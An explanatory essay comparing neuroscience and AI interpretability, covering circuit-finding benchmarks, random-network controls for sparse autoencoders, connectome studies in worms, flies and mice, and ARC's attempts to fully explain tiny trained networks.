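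An engineer would probably have chosen different experiments. Benster suggests varying the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour is clear, then on a few at a time to identify the logic gates, and then on larger circuits. This is practical for an adder. An adder that takes two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, and so 131,072 input combinations. The simulator runs 1,000 steps per second, so at one combination per step it could try them all in a little over two minutes. But the experimenter has to know which 17 wires to choose, and that requires the idea of an adder. Jonas and Kording likewise say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

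People with the right ideas have learned a great deal from these images. In 2013 the engineer Ken Shirriff traced the gates that set the 6502 status flag that records when an arithmetic result is too large. He knew from the chip's documentation what the flag was for, which fits Marr's view that one should start from the task. For this chip, then, the methods were inadequate even though the recordings were sufficient. Jonas and Kording tested standard techniques, several of them decades old, and don't claim that every method would fail. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with "the approaches they are currently taking".

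### Networks built from programs

Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid much of the argument about whether the test system is similar enough. Those who work on *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain trained networks by their internal parts, and they can test their methods on networks built from a known program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that turns readable code into the weights of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a list of activations for each token, and components called attention heads carry information from one token to another.

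One of the test programs reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a x", it should output 1, then 1/2, then 2/3. In the compiled network, some units mark each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks so far. These parts and their connections are the network's *circuit* for the task. A good method should find the circuit and leave out the rest of the network.

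Compiled networks are unusual, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more natural-looking networks to follow the same programs. They ran a network on two inputs, copied one component's activations from the second run into the first, and trained the output to change as the program's would. For example, if the marks for "a a x" replace those for "x a x", the final answer should fall from 2/3 to 1/3. They also swapped the activations of components that were supposed to play no part, and penalised the network if its output changed. Without that penalty, components outside the intended circuit sometimes contributed to the output.

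Gupta and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which lacked this kind of ground truth, had been much less conclusive. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effects of all the individual removals at once, did poorly.

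Its weakness is that it estimates each effect from the slope at the starting point. For example, if removing a connection changes the input of a ReLU unit from −1 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 3. But the slope at −1 is zero, so the method predicts no effect. A refined version averages the slope along the way. The slope is 0 for a quarter of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the change of 4 gives the correct effect of 3. In the tests, this version was highly competitive with ACDC.

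So good methods can recover much of a known program, at least in small networks. *MIB* (2025), a later set of tests, also covers ordinary language models, partly because tasks with hand-crafted circuits are relatively simple. Realistic test cases are also hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied Gupta and colleagues' training procedure to 30 candidate cases, and only 8 passed its check. A network trained to contain one tidy circuit may also be easier to analyse than one trained without that constraint, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports doubts about whether results on artificial test cases apply to naturally trained transformers.

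For ordinary language models, the usual substitute for a ground truth is a circuit that people worked out by hand in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that has appeared only once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that different combinations of method and measure pick out different parts of this circuit and that none recovers the whole. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which proposes a new method, reports that it recovers more of the circuit than most rivals. Methods that search by optimisation recovered much less, even when they could select 200 components.

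These results are weaker evidence than those from compiled networks. The people who found the GPT-2 circuit relied on interventions too, so when an automated method disagrees with them, either could be wrong. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* finds no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by removing everything else and seeing whether the behaviour remains. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the result depends on how the removal is done, and this choice can even reverse the ranking of methods. For example, if a component outputs 5 for every input and a later one relies on that 5, setting the first to zero ruins the answer, but setting it to its average changes nothing. Setting it to zero therefore makes the component look essential even though it carries no information about the input.

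### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Another kind of test uses a system with nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the analysis had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 false alarms are likely.

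The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. On 300 film reviews, parts of the random network seemed to respond to whether a review was positive, but this result disappears after a standard correction for multiple tests. A simple classifier could also use the network's activations to identify positive reviews better than chance, for a different reason. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so "terrible" probably still leaves a recognisable trace. The activations therefore contained the information, although the network had never learned to use it.

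In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control on *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They applied them to trained language models and to versions with random weights. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to try to recognise where the feature was active. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Scores fell almost to chance only when fresh random noise replaced the usual input for each occurrence of a word.

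A label such as "active on the word *dog*" could accurately describe a feature of a random network, because most of those features responded to one token or a few, and a random network reacts consistently to the same token. A high score therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence that the network had learned something. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, a difference the score didn't measure. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in smaller models, and they don't claim that the features of trained models are meaningless.

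In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They held each feature close to a randomly chosen direction, which hardly affected the usual scores. Interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. In a test of whether editing features could make a model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, the score was 0.73, against 0.72 for a normal autoencoder. Training could still turn the features up to 37 degrees from their starting directions, though. When they fixed the directions completely, the editing score dropped to about 0.6.

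*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing any finding with what the same method returns on a randomised network, but calls this a low bar. If the results differ, the finding depends on training, though several incompatible explanations could all pass this test.

For a stricter test, Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each sample was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced roughly two thirds of the variation but found almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which must use a fixed number of features for each sample, recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200. The samples therefore contained enough information to identify nearly all the features, but the other three designs failed to extract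 it.

TopK did worse when some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real language models. The most common feature appeared in about one in 16 samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Under these conditions, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

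## What fuller measurement of brains has and has not explained

Jonas and Kording had more complete data on their microprocessor than any neuroscientist has had on a brain. Standard methods still could not explain the processor with those data, but a brain is a different object, and instruments cannot yet measure most of its workings. We can therefore examine what happened each time the instruments improved, and how much of each gain came from the new data.

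### The case for measuring first

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve fibre carries a spike. They worked on the squid's giant axon, which is wide enough to hold a wire, and used the voltage clamp, a circuit that keeps the voltage across a cell's membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to do so. They recorded how sodium and potassium currents rise and fall at each voltage and wrote equations to fit the recordings. They then used the equations to calculate that a spike would travel at 18.8 metres per second in an axon without the clamp. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second, and they had not used it to fit the equations.

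Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, want to do something similar for a whole nervous system. Edward Boyden builds neuroscience instruments at MIT, and Körding also co-wrote the microprocessor study. They argue that a brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule, so almost any hypothesis about it will be wrong. They also argue that testing hypotheses one at a time seldom reveals how the whole works. Neuroscientists have made major discoveries this way, such as finding cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, but these did not make the next discovery much easier. In electronics, each step made the next one faster because engineers knew the parts and how they interacted.

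Boyden and Körding therefore propose to measure the parts first, beginning with a small worm. Researchers would activate each neuron while recording the others, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal, and repeat this in many animals. They would then use the results to build a simulation and test it. For example, they could remove an ion channel from the simulated worm and the gene for that channel from a real one, then compare the two. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of a long report on simulating brains, identifies the main barrier to better models as a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms".

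The comparison with electronics is weaker than it looks. Physicists' knowledge of electrons in silicon made the transistor possible, but engineers could build a computer from transistors only because Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and others had already worked out logic circuits and stored programs without using silicon. Jonas and Kording also started with a simulation built from known parts, and they then had to explain the chip. Still, Boyden and Körding intend people to experiment on their simulated worm, and turbulence researchers learned a great deal by altering simulations that they could not yet explain.

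### How much anyone can record

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. By 2021 Stevenson had revised the estimate to six years, according to xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). Both figures are for electrodes. Researchers can record more cells with *calcium imaging*, in which they genetically alter neurons to glow when calcium flows in, as it does after a spike, and view them through a microscope. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the present range at tens of thousands to millions of neurons in small animals, about 100 times the number 25 years ago, which is a doubling every four years or slightly less.

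If the number of neurons that can be recorded at once doubles every six years, going from a million to the human brain's 86 billion would take about 98 years. Calcium imaging also blurs the timing of spikes, because the glow can last hundreds of times longer than the spike. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, nobody has yet recorded 95 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, during any behaviour, with enough precision to pick out single spikes.

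Recording more neurons does not help with every question. A tuning curve for one neuron is no better if the experimenter records a thousand others at the same time, as Stevenson and Kording point out. Analyses of how neurons interact do become more accurate, but they also become larger. A hundred neurons can influence each other in 9,900 ways, counting each direction separately, and 10,000 neurons in nearly 100 million. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected the bottleneck to move from obtaining data to interpreting it, and wrote that data "does not suffice" to understand how people perceive, think and act. In a later article, he and Boyden were more hopeful about data, but they wanted a different kind, in which experimenters alter each part as well as observe it.

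Neurons also signal in ways other than spikes. Marblestone and Boyden (2014), in *Designing Tools for Assumption-Proof Brain Mapping*, list signals that most recordings and wiring diagrams leave out. Some neurons pass current directly to each other through channels called gap junctions. Some release *neuropeptides*, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells with no synapse in between. Nitric oxide, a gas, passes through cell membranes, and other messengers travel backwards across a synapse, from the receiving cell to the sending one. Judging a synapse's strength from its structure might require locating individual proteins, at a resolution of tens of nanometres or better. Adult neurons can also change which chemical they release. And an electron microscope can only map a dead, sliced brain, so the map doesn't show how learning changes the brain over time.

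Researchers who use a tool that cannot detect some mechanism are in effect assuming that the mechanism does not matter. Marblestone and Boyden grant that this is often reasonable. Someone studying a few seconds of activity can probably ignore changes in genes that take hours. But they say neuroscientists have not agreed on which data would be enough, and in a longer version of the essay they compare this to sequencing a genome when people know of only three of the four letters. Better instruments alone can't establish when the list of necessary data is complete. Physicists can calculate which details of a gas they can ignore, but neuroscientists have no similar calculation, so the only safe plan is to measure everything, which is why the tool-builders begin with a very small animal.

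### A worm with a complete map

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a map of its neurons and their connections, the first *connectome* of a whole nervous system. They had traced the connections by hand through thousands of electron-microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes, however, that the map left a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. In 1985, before the map was published, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and so identified the cells that make a worm back away from a touch on the head.

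People could not calculate from the map how activity would spread. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured it instead. They engineered worms whose neurons glowed when active and could be switched on with light. In each of 113 immobilised worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes, and recorded the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

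Randi and colleagues then compared these responses with a simulation based on the connectome. They estimated each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes active in each cell. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When they instead chose the strengths and signs that best fit the measured responses, using only the connections in the connectome, the fit improved but was still poor.

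Part of the explanation was chemical signalling outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides in the normal way. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and judging by the wiring, three particular types of cell should not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through signalling outside the synapses, many of them faster than anyone had expected of peptides, and they regard 53 as a minimum. Peptides can also reverse the overall effect of a connection. One temperature-sensing neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour through a synapse, but the peptides it releases excite the neighbour enough to outweigh this.

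This is about as close as the evidence comes to a gain from measurement alone. Finding that the connectome omits working connections required no theory of what the worm computes, and thinking about the connectome could not have revealed which ones were missing. But the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses badly, so peptides do not fully explain the mismatch. The simulation's assumptions about how fast neurons respond could be wrong. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, crawling at 0.02 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

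The atlas was better than the connectome at predicting which neurons are active together without stimulation. But this result concerns a worm held still, and it does not explain how a worm chooses between feeding and fleeing. Modellers also continue to work from the wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) sorts neurons into groups that synchronize in a wiring-based simulation. These groups differ from six communities that others had found in the atlas, though the two analyses do not cover exactly the same neurons. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only the neurons behind forward and backward movement, and finds a built-in bias towards going forward. Neither paper tries to meet the standard set in Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, which is that a simulated worm should react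 to a poke as a real one would and keep behaving realistically over time.

### A fly's wiring and the task it serves

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an early version of it into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple electrical properties. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons that real flies need to extend their mouthparts and feed. Knowing the wiring and whether each connection excites or inhibits was enough to predict this reflex well, perhaps because only a few steps separate the taste cells from the muscles.

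Vision is harder. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used older maps of part of the fly's visual system to build a network with 64 types of cell, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The maps showed how many synapses connect the cells, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each cell responds. The researchers assumed that all cells of one type are alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

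The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real fly neurons. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or to light getting darker, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also identified the T4 and T5 cells as the fly's motion detectors.

The models even show how a T4 cell tells one direction from another. A cell that responds most to upward motion receives fast excitation from one point in the image and slower inhibition from a point just above it. Suppose a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to move between the two points, and the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds after the edge crosses the upper point. An edge moving up excites the cell at once, and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later, too late to cancel the excitation. An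 edge moving down crosses the upper point first, so the inhibition arrives just as the edge reaches the lower point and cancels the excitation.

Horace Barlow and William Levick had proposed this kind of delayed veto in 1965 for cells in a rabbit's eye. Lappalainen and colleagues did not build it into their network, but they did have to train the network to detect motion, and biologists had established over decades that this was the circuit's task. When they kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the models still predicted responses to brightening and darkening fairly well but predicted responses to direction poorly. Models trained on the task also predicted poorly when they included only which types of cell connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells. This gain needed both a measurement and a theory of the task, much as Marr would have expected, although he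 would probably not have expected the detailed wiring to matter so much.

Even the two together did not determine the answer. In one group of the 50 models, a T4 cell responded most strongly to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In a second group the same cell responded most strongly to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than 0.4 per cent. These two groups also differed in whether certain inputs to the cell respond to brightening or darkening, so recording from just one of those inputs would be enough to choose between them.

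Researchers have also drawn quite different conclusions from the whole fly connectome. Studies that count the steps between neurons find short paths between almost any two, which suggests that signals could spread throughout the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) calculates how activity would flow through the connections and finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect the rest. It leaves it to future experiments to test which conclusion is right by stimulating neurons and recording what follows.

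Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, went furthest without recordings or training. He predicted from the wiring alone that six types of cell help the fly see shapes by responding to the angle of a line or edge. He could do this partly because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found such cells in cats more than 60 years earlier, so he knew what pattern of connections would be interesting. Seung presents his conclusions as predictions for others to test.

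### One rhythm from many circuits

A wiring diagram can leave so much open because the strengths of connections can make up for each other. Take a neuron that receives an input of 10, multiplied by a strength w, and also excites itself with strength s. Its activity r settles where

r = 10w + sr, so r = 10w/(1 − s)

The activity is 20 if w is 1 and s is 0.5, and also if w is 1.6 and s is 0.2. The wiring diagram and steady activity are the same in both cases, but the neurons differ. A drug that blocks self-excitation would reduce the activity to 10 in the first case and only to 16 in the second.

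In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed that neural circuits with very different components can produce similar rhythms. They studied a small cluster of neurons that makes the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters contract in a regular order, modelling its core as three neurons joined by seven synapses. They combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each synapse, making 20.25 million circuits. About 450,000 of these produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters. Some had weak synapses where others had strong ones, and their neurons also differed in their ion channels. Researchers later found that the ion channels of real crabs also vary severalfold between animals.

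These results support the tool-builders in one respect. Marder's group had shown in 2002 that even when several different settings of a model neuron all work, their average may not. Likewise, a circuit that combined one animal's wiring with a second's synapse strengths and a third's ion channels might not work. Boyden and Körding therefore have good reason to insist on measuring everything in the same worm.

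In another respect, the results count against relying on measurement. A complete list of one lobster's settings would explain that lobster's rhythm but be wrong for the next lobster. The lobsters share a relation between the settings, like w = 2(1 − s) in the example above. People could find such a relation by measuring many animals, but only if they thought to look for relations instead of typical values. Marder's group could also tell which circuits "worked" only because they knew what the rhythm was for, but nobody can write down the correct output for most circuits in a mammal's brain.

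Theory now gives some idea of when a connectome is enough to predict neurons' activity. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used artificial networks as stand-ins for brains and trained copies with the same wiring but unknown properties for each neuron. The copies often learned the original's task, but their neurons behaved quite differently from the original's. Recording a small share of the original's neurons usually removed this ambiguity, and the number required depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that read handwritten digits. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10 per cent of those it could reach, but 0.38 at 80 per cent. Even rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in every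 case.

Predicting activity may therefore require only a fairly modest amount of additional data. A brain with sparse wiring, a known task and a few recordings could be predictable long before anyone has measured every synapse. But all of these tests assume that the modeller knows the right equations for a neuron and has included every important kind of signal, and the worm's peptides give reason to doubt the second assumption.

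### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest attempt to record activity and map wiring in the same mammal is MICrONS, whose results appeared in 2025. Its researchers showed films to a mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in the visual parts of its cortex. They then sliced up a cubic millimetre of that tissue, roughly a 450th of a mouse's brain, and traced more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another 7 to 21 billion.

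Some findings came more or less directly from the map, such as that many inhibitory neurons are quite selective about which types of cell they connect to. Others came from testing a hypothesis. Neuroscientists had long suspected that neurons that respond to similar stimuli tend to be connected, and had seen this in small samples. The MICrONS researchers confirmed it both within and between areas of the visual cortex. This pattern doesn't explain how the mouse recognises anything, and neither does the rest of the dataset so far, though researchers have had it for only a year or so.

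An older survey of the same areas is a better candidate for a case where explanation failed despite plentiful data. In 2020, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute reported on nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice that had watched moving stripes, photographs, film clips and other images. The largest group of neurons did not respond reliably to any of these images. If textbook accounts of visual cortex were complete, such neurons should have been a minority.

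But this is not purely a conceptual limit either. In 2019 Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues reported filming the faces of mice while recording about 10,000 neurons at a time. They found that whisker twitches and other small movements predicted a good part of the activity in visual cortex that earlier experimenters had usually treated as noise. Those experimenters had access to cameras but no reason to film a mouse's face, and it took that measurement to show that the activity was related to movement.

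### Better predictions and harder models

People can also use large recordings to fit models that predict neurons' responses without copying the brain's wiring. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained an artificial network to name objects in pictures and compared its units with neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. Weighted sums of the units in the network's last layer accounted for about half of the variation in the neurons' responses that any model could be expected to explain. Models that scientists had spent decades designing by hand did considerably worse.

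Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that such gains come with a loss of understanding. Her main example is the motor cortex, which helps control movement. From the 1980s researchers used a simple method to work out from a monkey's neurons which way it intended to move its arm. The method assumes that each neuron has a favourite direction and fires less the further the intended movement is from it, following a cosine curve. For example, suppose four neurons favour right, up, left and down, and each fires 20 times a second plus 10 times the cosine of the angle between its favourite direction and the intended one. If the monkey intends to move 60 degrees above the rightward direction, they fire at 25, 28.7, 15 and 11.3. Subtracting 20 from each rate gives the length of an arrow in that neuron's favourite direction, or in the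 opposite direction if the result is negative. Added together, the arrows point 10 to the right and 17.3 up, which is 60 degrees above rightward.

It is easy to see how this method works and how it can go wrong. If twice as many neurons favour right and left as favour up and down, the sum points 20 to the right and 17.3 up, an angle of only 41 degrees. Neuroscientists now think that favourite directions are unevenly spread and that many neurons don't follow a cosine. Chirimuuta explains that the method still worked well when animals used it to steer a cursor, because their brains adjusted to the bias. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues replaced it with a trained network, which was more accurate but contained no rule that a person could read and criticise in this way.

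Crook and Kästner reply that Chirimuuta treats a model that is hard to understand as one that explains little. They argue that neuroscientists can combine such a model with the results of traditional methods. On their view, a complex model takes more work to understand, but its complexity doesn't limit what people can eventually learn from it.

The fly model is a good example for Crook and Kästner, since people can follow the delayed veto in a T4 cell without grasping all 734 of the model's trained parameters. But this works because every unit in the model stands for a known cell with known connections, so what people learn about a unit is a hypothesis about that cell. Chirimuuta's argument is about models of the functions that neurons compute, not models of anatomy. Crook and Kästner acknowledge this but doubt that the distinction matters. It does seem to matter, because the units in Yamins's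 network do not correspond to particular neurons in a monkey. His result supports the general claim that a system trained to recognise objects comes to respond somewhat as the visual cortex does, but it does not show how the monkey's neurons produce those responses. Whether the network can also help explain that depends on whether people can work out what its units are doing.

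## Small artificial networks with every number visible

It is easiest to judge whether people can work out what a network's units are doing when the network is small enough to print on one page. Researchers have complete access to it, as they do to any artificial network, and tests require almost no resources. If they still can't explain it, its size can't be the reason.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of these networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and did not succeed. Interpretability researchers were then debating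 whether to aim for full understanding or useful partial understanding, and ARC thought that those who wanted full understanding had spent too little time on slightly complex networks.

### Ten weights

The smallest network that ARC analysed in detail reads two numbers and reports the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It is a *recurrent* network, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and carries its activations from each step to the next. If h is the list of activations, which starts at zero, and x is the latest number, then

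new h = relu(W·h + v·x)

scores = U·(final h)

where W, v and U are tables of weights. The scores, called *logits*, show how strongly the network favours each position, and its answer is the position with the highest one.

With two units there are ten weights. ARC's researchers found a way to set them by hand, using only 1 and −1, so that the network is always right:

new h1 = relu(x − h1 + h2)

new h2 = relu(−x + h1 − h2)

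first logit = h1 − h2

second logit = −h1 + h2

Suppose the inputs are 1 and then 3. After the first number, h1 is relu(1) = 1 and h2 is relu(−1) = 0. After the second, h1 is relu(3 − 1 + 0) = 2 and h2 is relu(−3 + 1 − 0) = 0. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. If the numbers come in the opposite order, the logits are −2 and 2.

This network's first logit is always the second number minus the first, and its second logit is the reverse. It needs two units because relu sets negative values to zero, so one unit keeps the difference when it is positive and the other keeps it when it is negative.

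The trained network has less tidy weights and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC's researchers could explain that figure too. If each pair of numbers is plotted as a point on a plane, lines through the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the gap between the logits is a fixed multiple of the first number minus a fixed multiple of the second. In four of the wedges, the sizes of these multiples guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the pairs whose numbers are nearly equal. There the two multiples should be identical but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the line where the numbers are equal. The wrong answers lie between these lines, on both sides of the origin, and take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle, or about one part in 13,000.

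### Two standards for an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well the network performs. Its researchers have to deduce the estimate from the weights, and they may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network chooses between ten positions, 10 per cent is an acceptable but very crude first estimate of its accuracy.

They judge an estimate partly by its error for a given amount of computation. Its competitor is *sampling*, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, the mean squared error from n samples is

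p(1 − p)/n

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, so estimating its accuracy from 10,000 samples gives a mean squared error of 0.0000045, or a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Each sample takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and a laptop can run all 10,000 in well under a second. An explanation passes if it leads to an equally accurate estimate with the same amount of computation, on average over many similar networks. For the ten-weight network, a handful of operations matched the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the conjecture that a method at least as good as sampling always exists.

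The stricter standard is *surprise accounting*, which measures, in bits, the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. Finding that a weight is positive when it could equally have been negative adds one bit, and finding a match that had one chance in 2,048 adds 11, because 2^11 is 2,048. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy is added to the total. ARC's researchers claim full understanding if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that went into training. For example, if one in a thousand random settings of the weights would have done as well, training had to supply about ten bits of selection.

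For the ten-weight network, checking the signs of all the weights took 10 bits. Checking whether each of the four weights between units was larger or smaller than 1 in size took another 4. Comparing the two multiples in the four easy wedges took 4 more, and finding them nearly equal in the other two wedges took 11 each, for a total of 10 + 4 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. ARC's researchers consider it plausible that training supplied about that much selection, but they did not measure it. The only firm upper limit is the storage size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32.

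The standard matters more for larger networks, where it rules out explanations that merely list cases. Checking six wedges one by one is acceptable. But the 432-parameter network has 16 units and reads ten numbers, so its units could in principle be on or off in 2^160 combinations, although many of these never occur. Its weights take up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that needed a one-bit check for each of 14,000 combinations would take more bits than the weights themselves.

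The 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time, is too complicated to explain satisfactorily by checking every case. ARC's researchers shortened the work by finding approximate symmetries, which let them treat similar cases together. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They could also build a version by hand that was right 99.99 per cent of the time, but they are less sure that they fully understand this network.

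### Sixteen units and ten numbers

In the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers looked for units that depend on only a few others. Units 2 and 4 form an almost separate pair, which works approximately like this:

new u2 = u2 + u4

new u4 = relu(x − u2 − u4)

Suppose the network reads 2, 5 and 3. After the 2, u2 is 0 and u4 is 2. After the 5, u2 is 2 and u4 is 5 − 0 − 2 = 3. After the 3, u2 is 5 and u4 is relu(3 − 2 − 3) = 0. So u2 holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and u4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, or zero if every number so far is negative.

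Units 6 and 7 use this pair:

new u6 = relu(u2 − x)

new u7 = relu(u2 + u4 − x)

When the 3 arrives, u2 is still 2 and u4 is still 3, so u6 becomes 0 and u7 becomes 2. Adding the latest number back to each gives 3 and 5. The 5 is the largest of all three numbers, and the 3 is the largest when the second-latest number is left out, which ARC calls a *leave-one-out maximum*. Since 3 is less than 5, the omitted number was the largest and the 3 is the second-largest. Unit 1 does the same with the third-latest number left out.

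ARC's researchers extended this pattern by hand into a network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. This network uses 22 units, but the trained one has only 16 and so can't contain the same design with a separate unit for each part.

The analysis stopped after those five units. Most of the other 11 receive strong signals from many units, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. They had also rounded weights that were only close to 0 or 1, and the resulting errors grow in units that depend on other units. They could describe several parts of the network and design a better one, but could not deduce the figure of 95.3 per cent.

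Readers of ARC's post got somewhat further. One found a formula that accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the signals that four units receive from the rest. It uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted most of the units into groups he called comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. The comments also report that removing almost any unit badly damages the network, and that its accuracy rises to 100 per cent when all inputs but the two largest are set to zero. Its mistakes therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers.

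Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked whether one of these accounts could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy. That would mean deducing the correlations between units from the weights, whereas the readers had mostly observed them. In a later comment that appears to concern the same networks, he called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and could recall no other work on the networks in six months. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August 2026 at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Hilton (2026) still said that matching sampling can be surprisingly difficult. ARC had posted no solution by late September.

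ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network more efficiently than sampling does. It calculates averages and other statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. This resembles the physics of a gas, in which independent details cancel out. Training makes the weights depend on each other, so an estimate for a trained network has to account for whatever structure training produced. The same researcher admits that ARC does not "have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning.

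### Whether a wing would pass

By these standards, engineers don't fully understand an ordinary wing, because their formula for turbulent friction rests on measurements in pipes, which ARC's rules would not allow. But few people would conclude that aerodynamics has failed to explain wings. People can also understand how a machine works without being able to calculate how often it fails, as when a mechanic can explain every part of an engine but doesn't know its failure rate.

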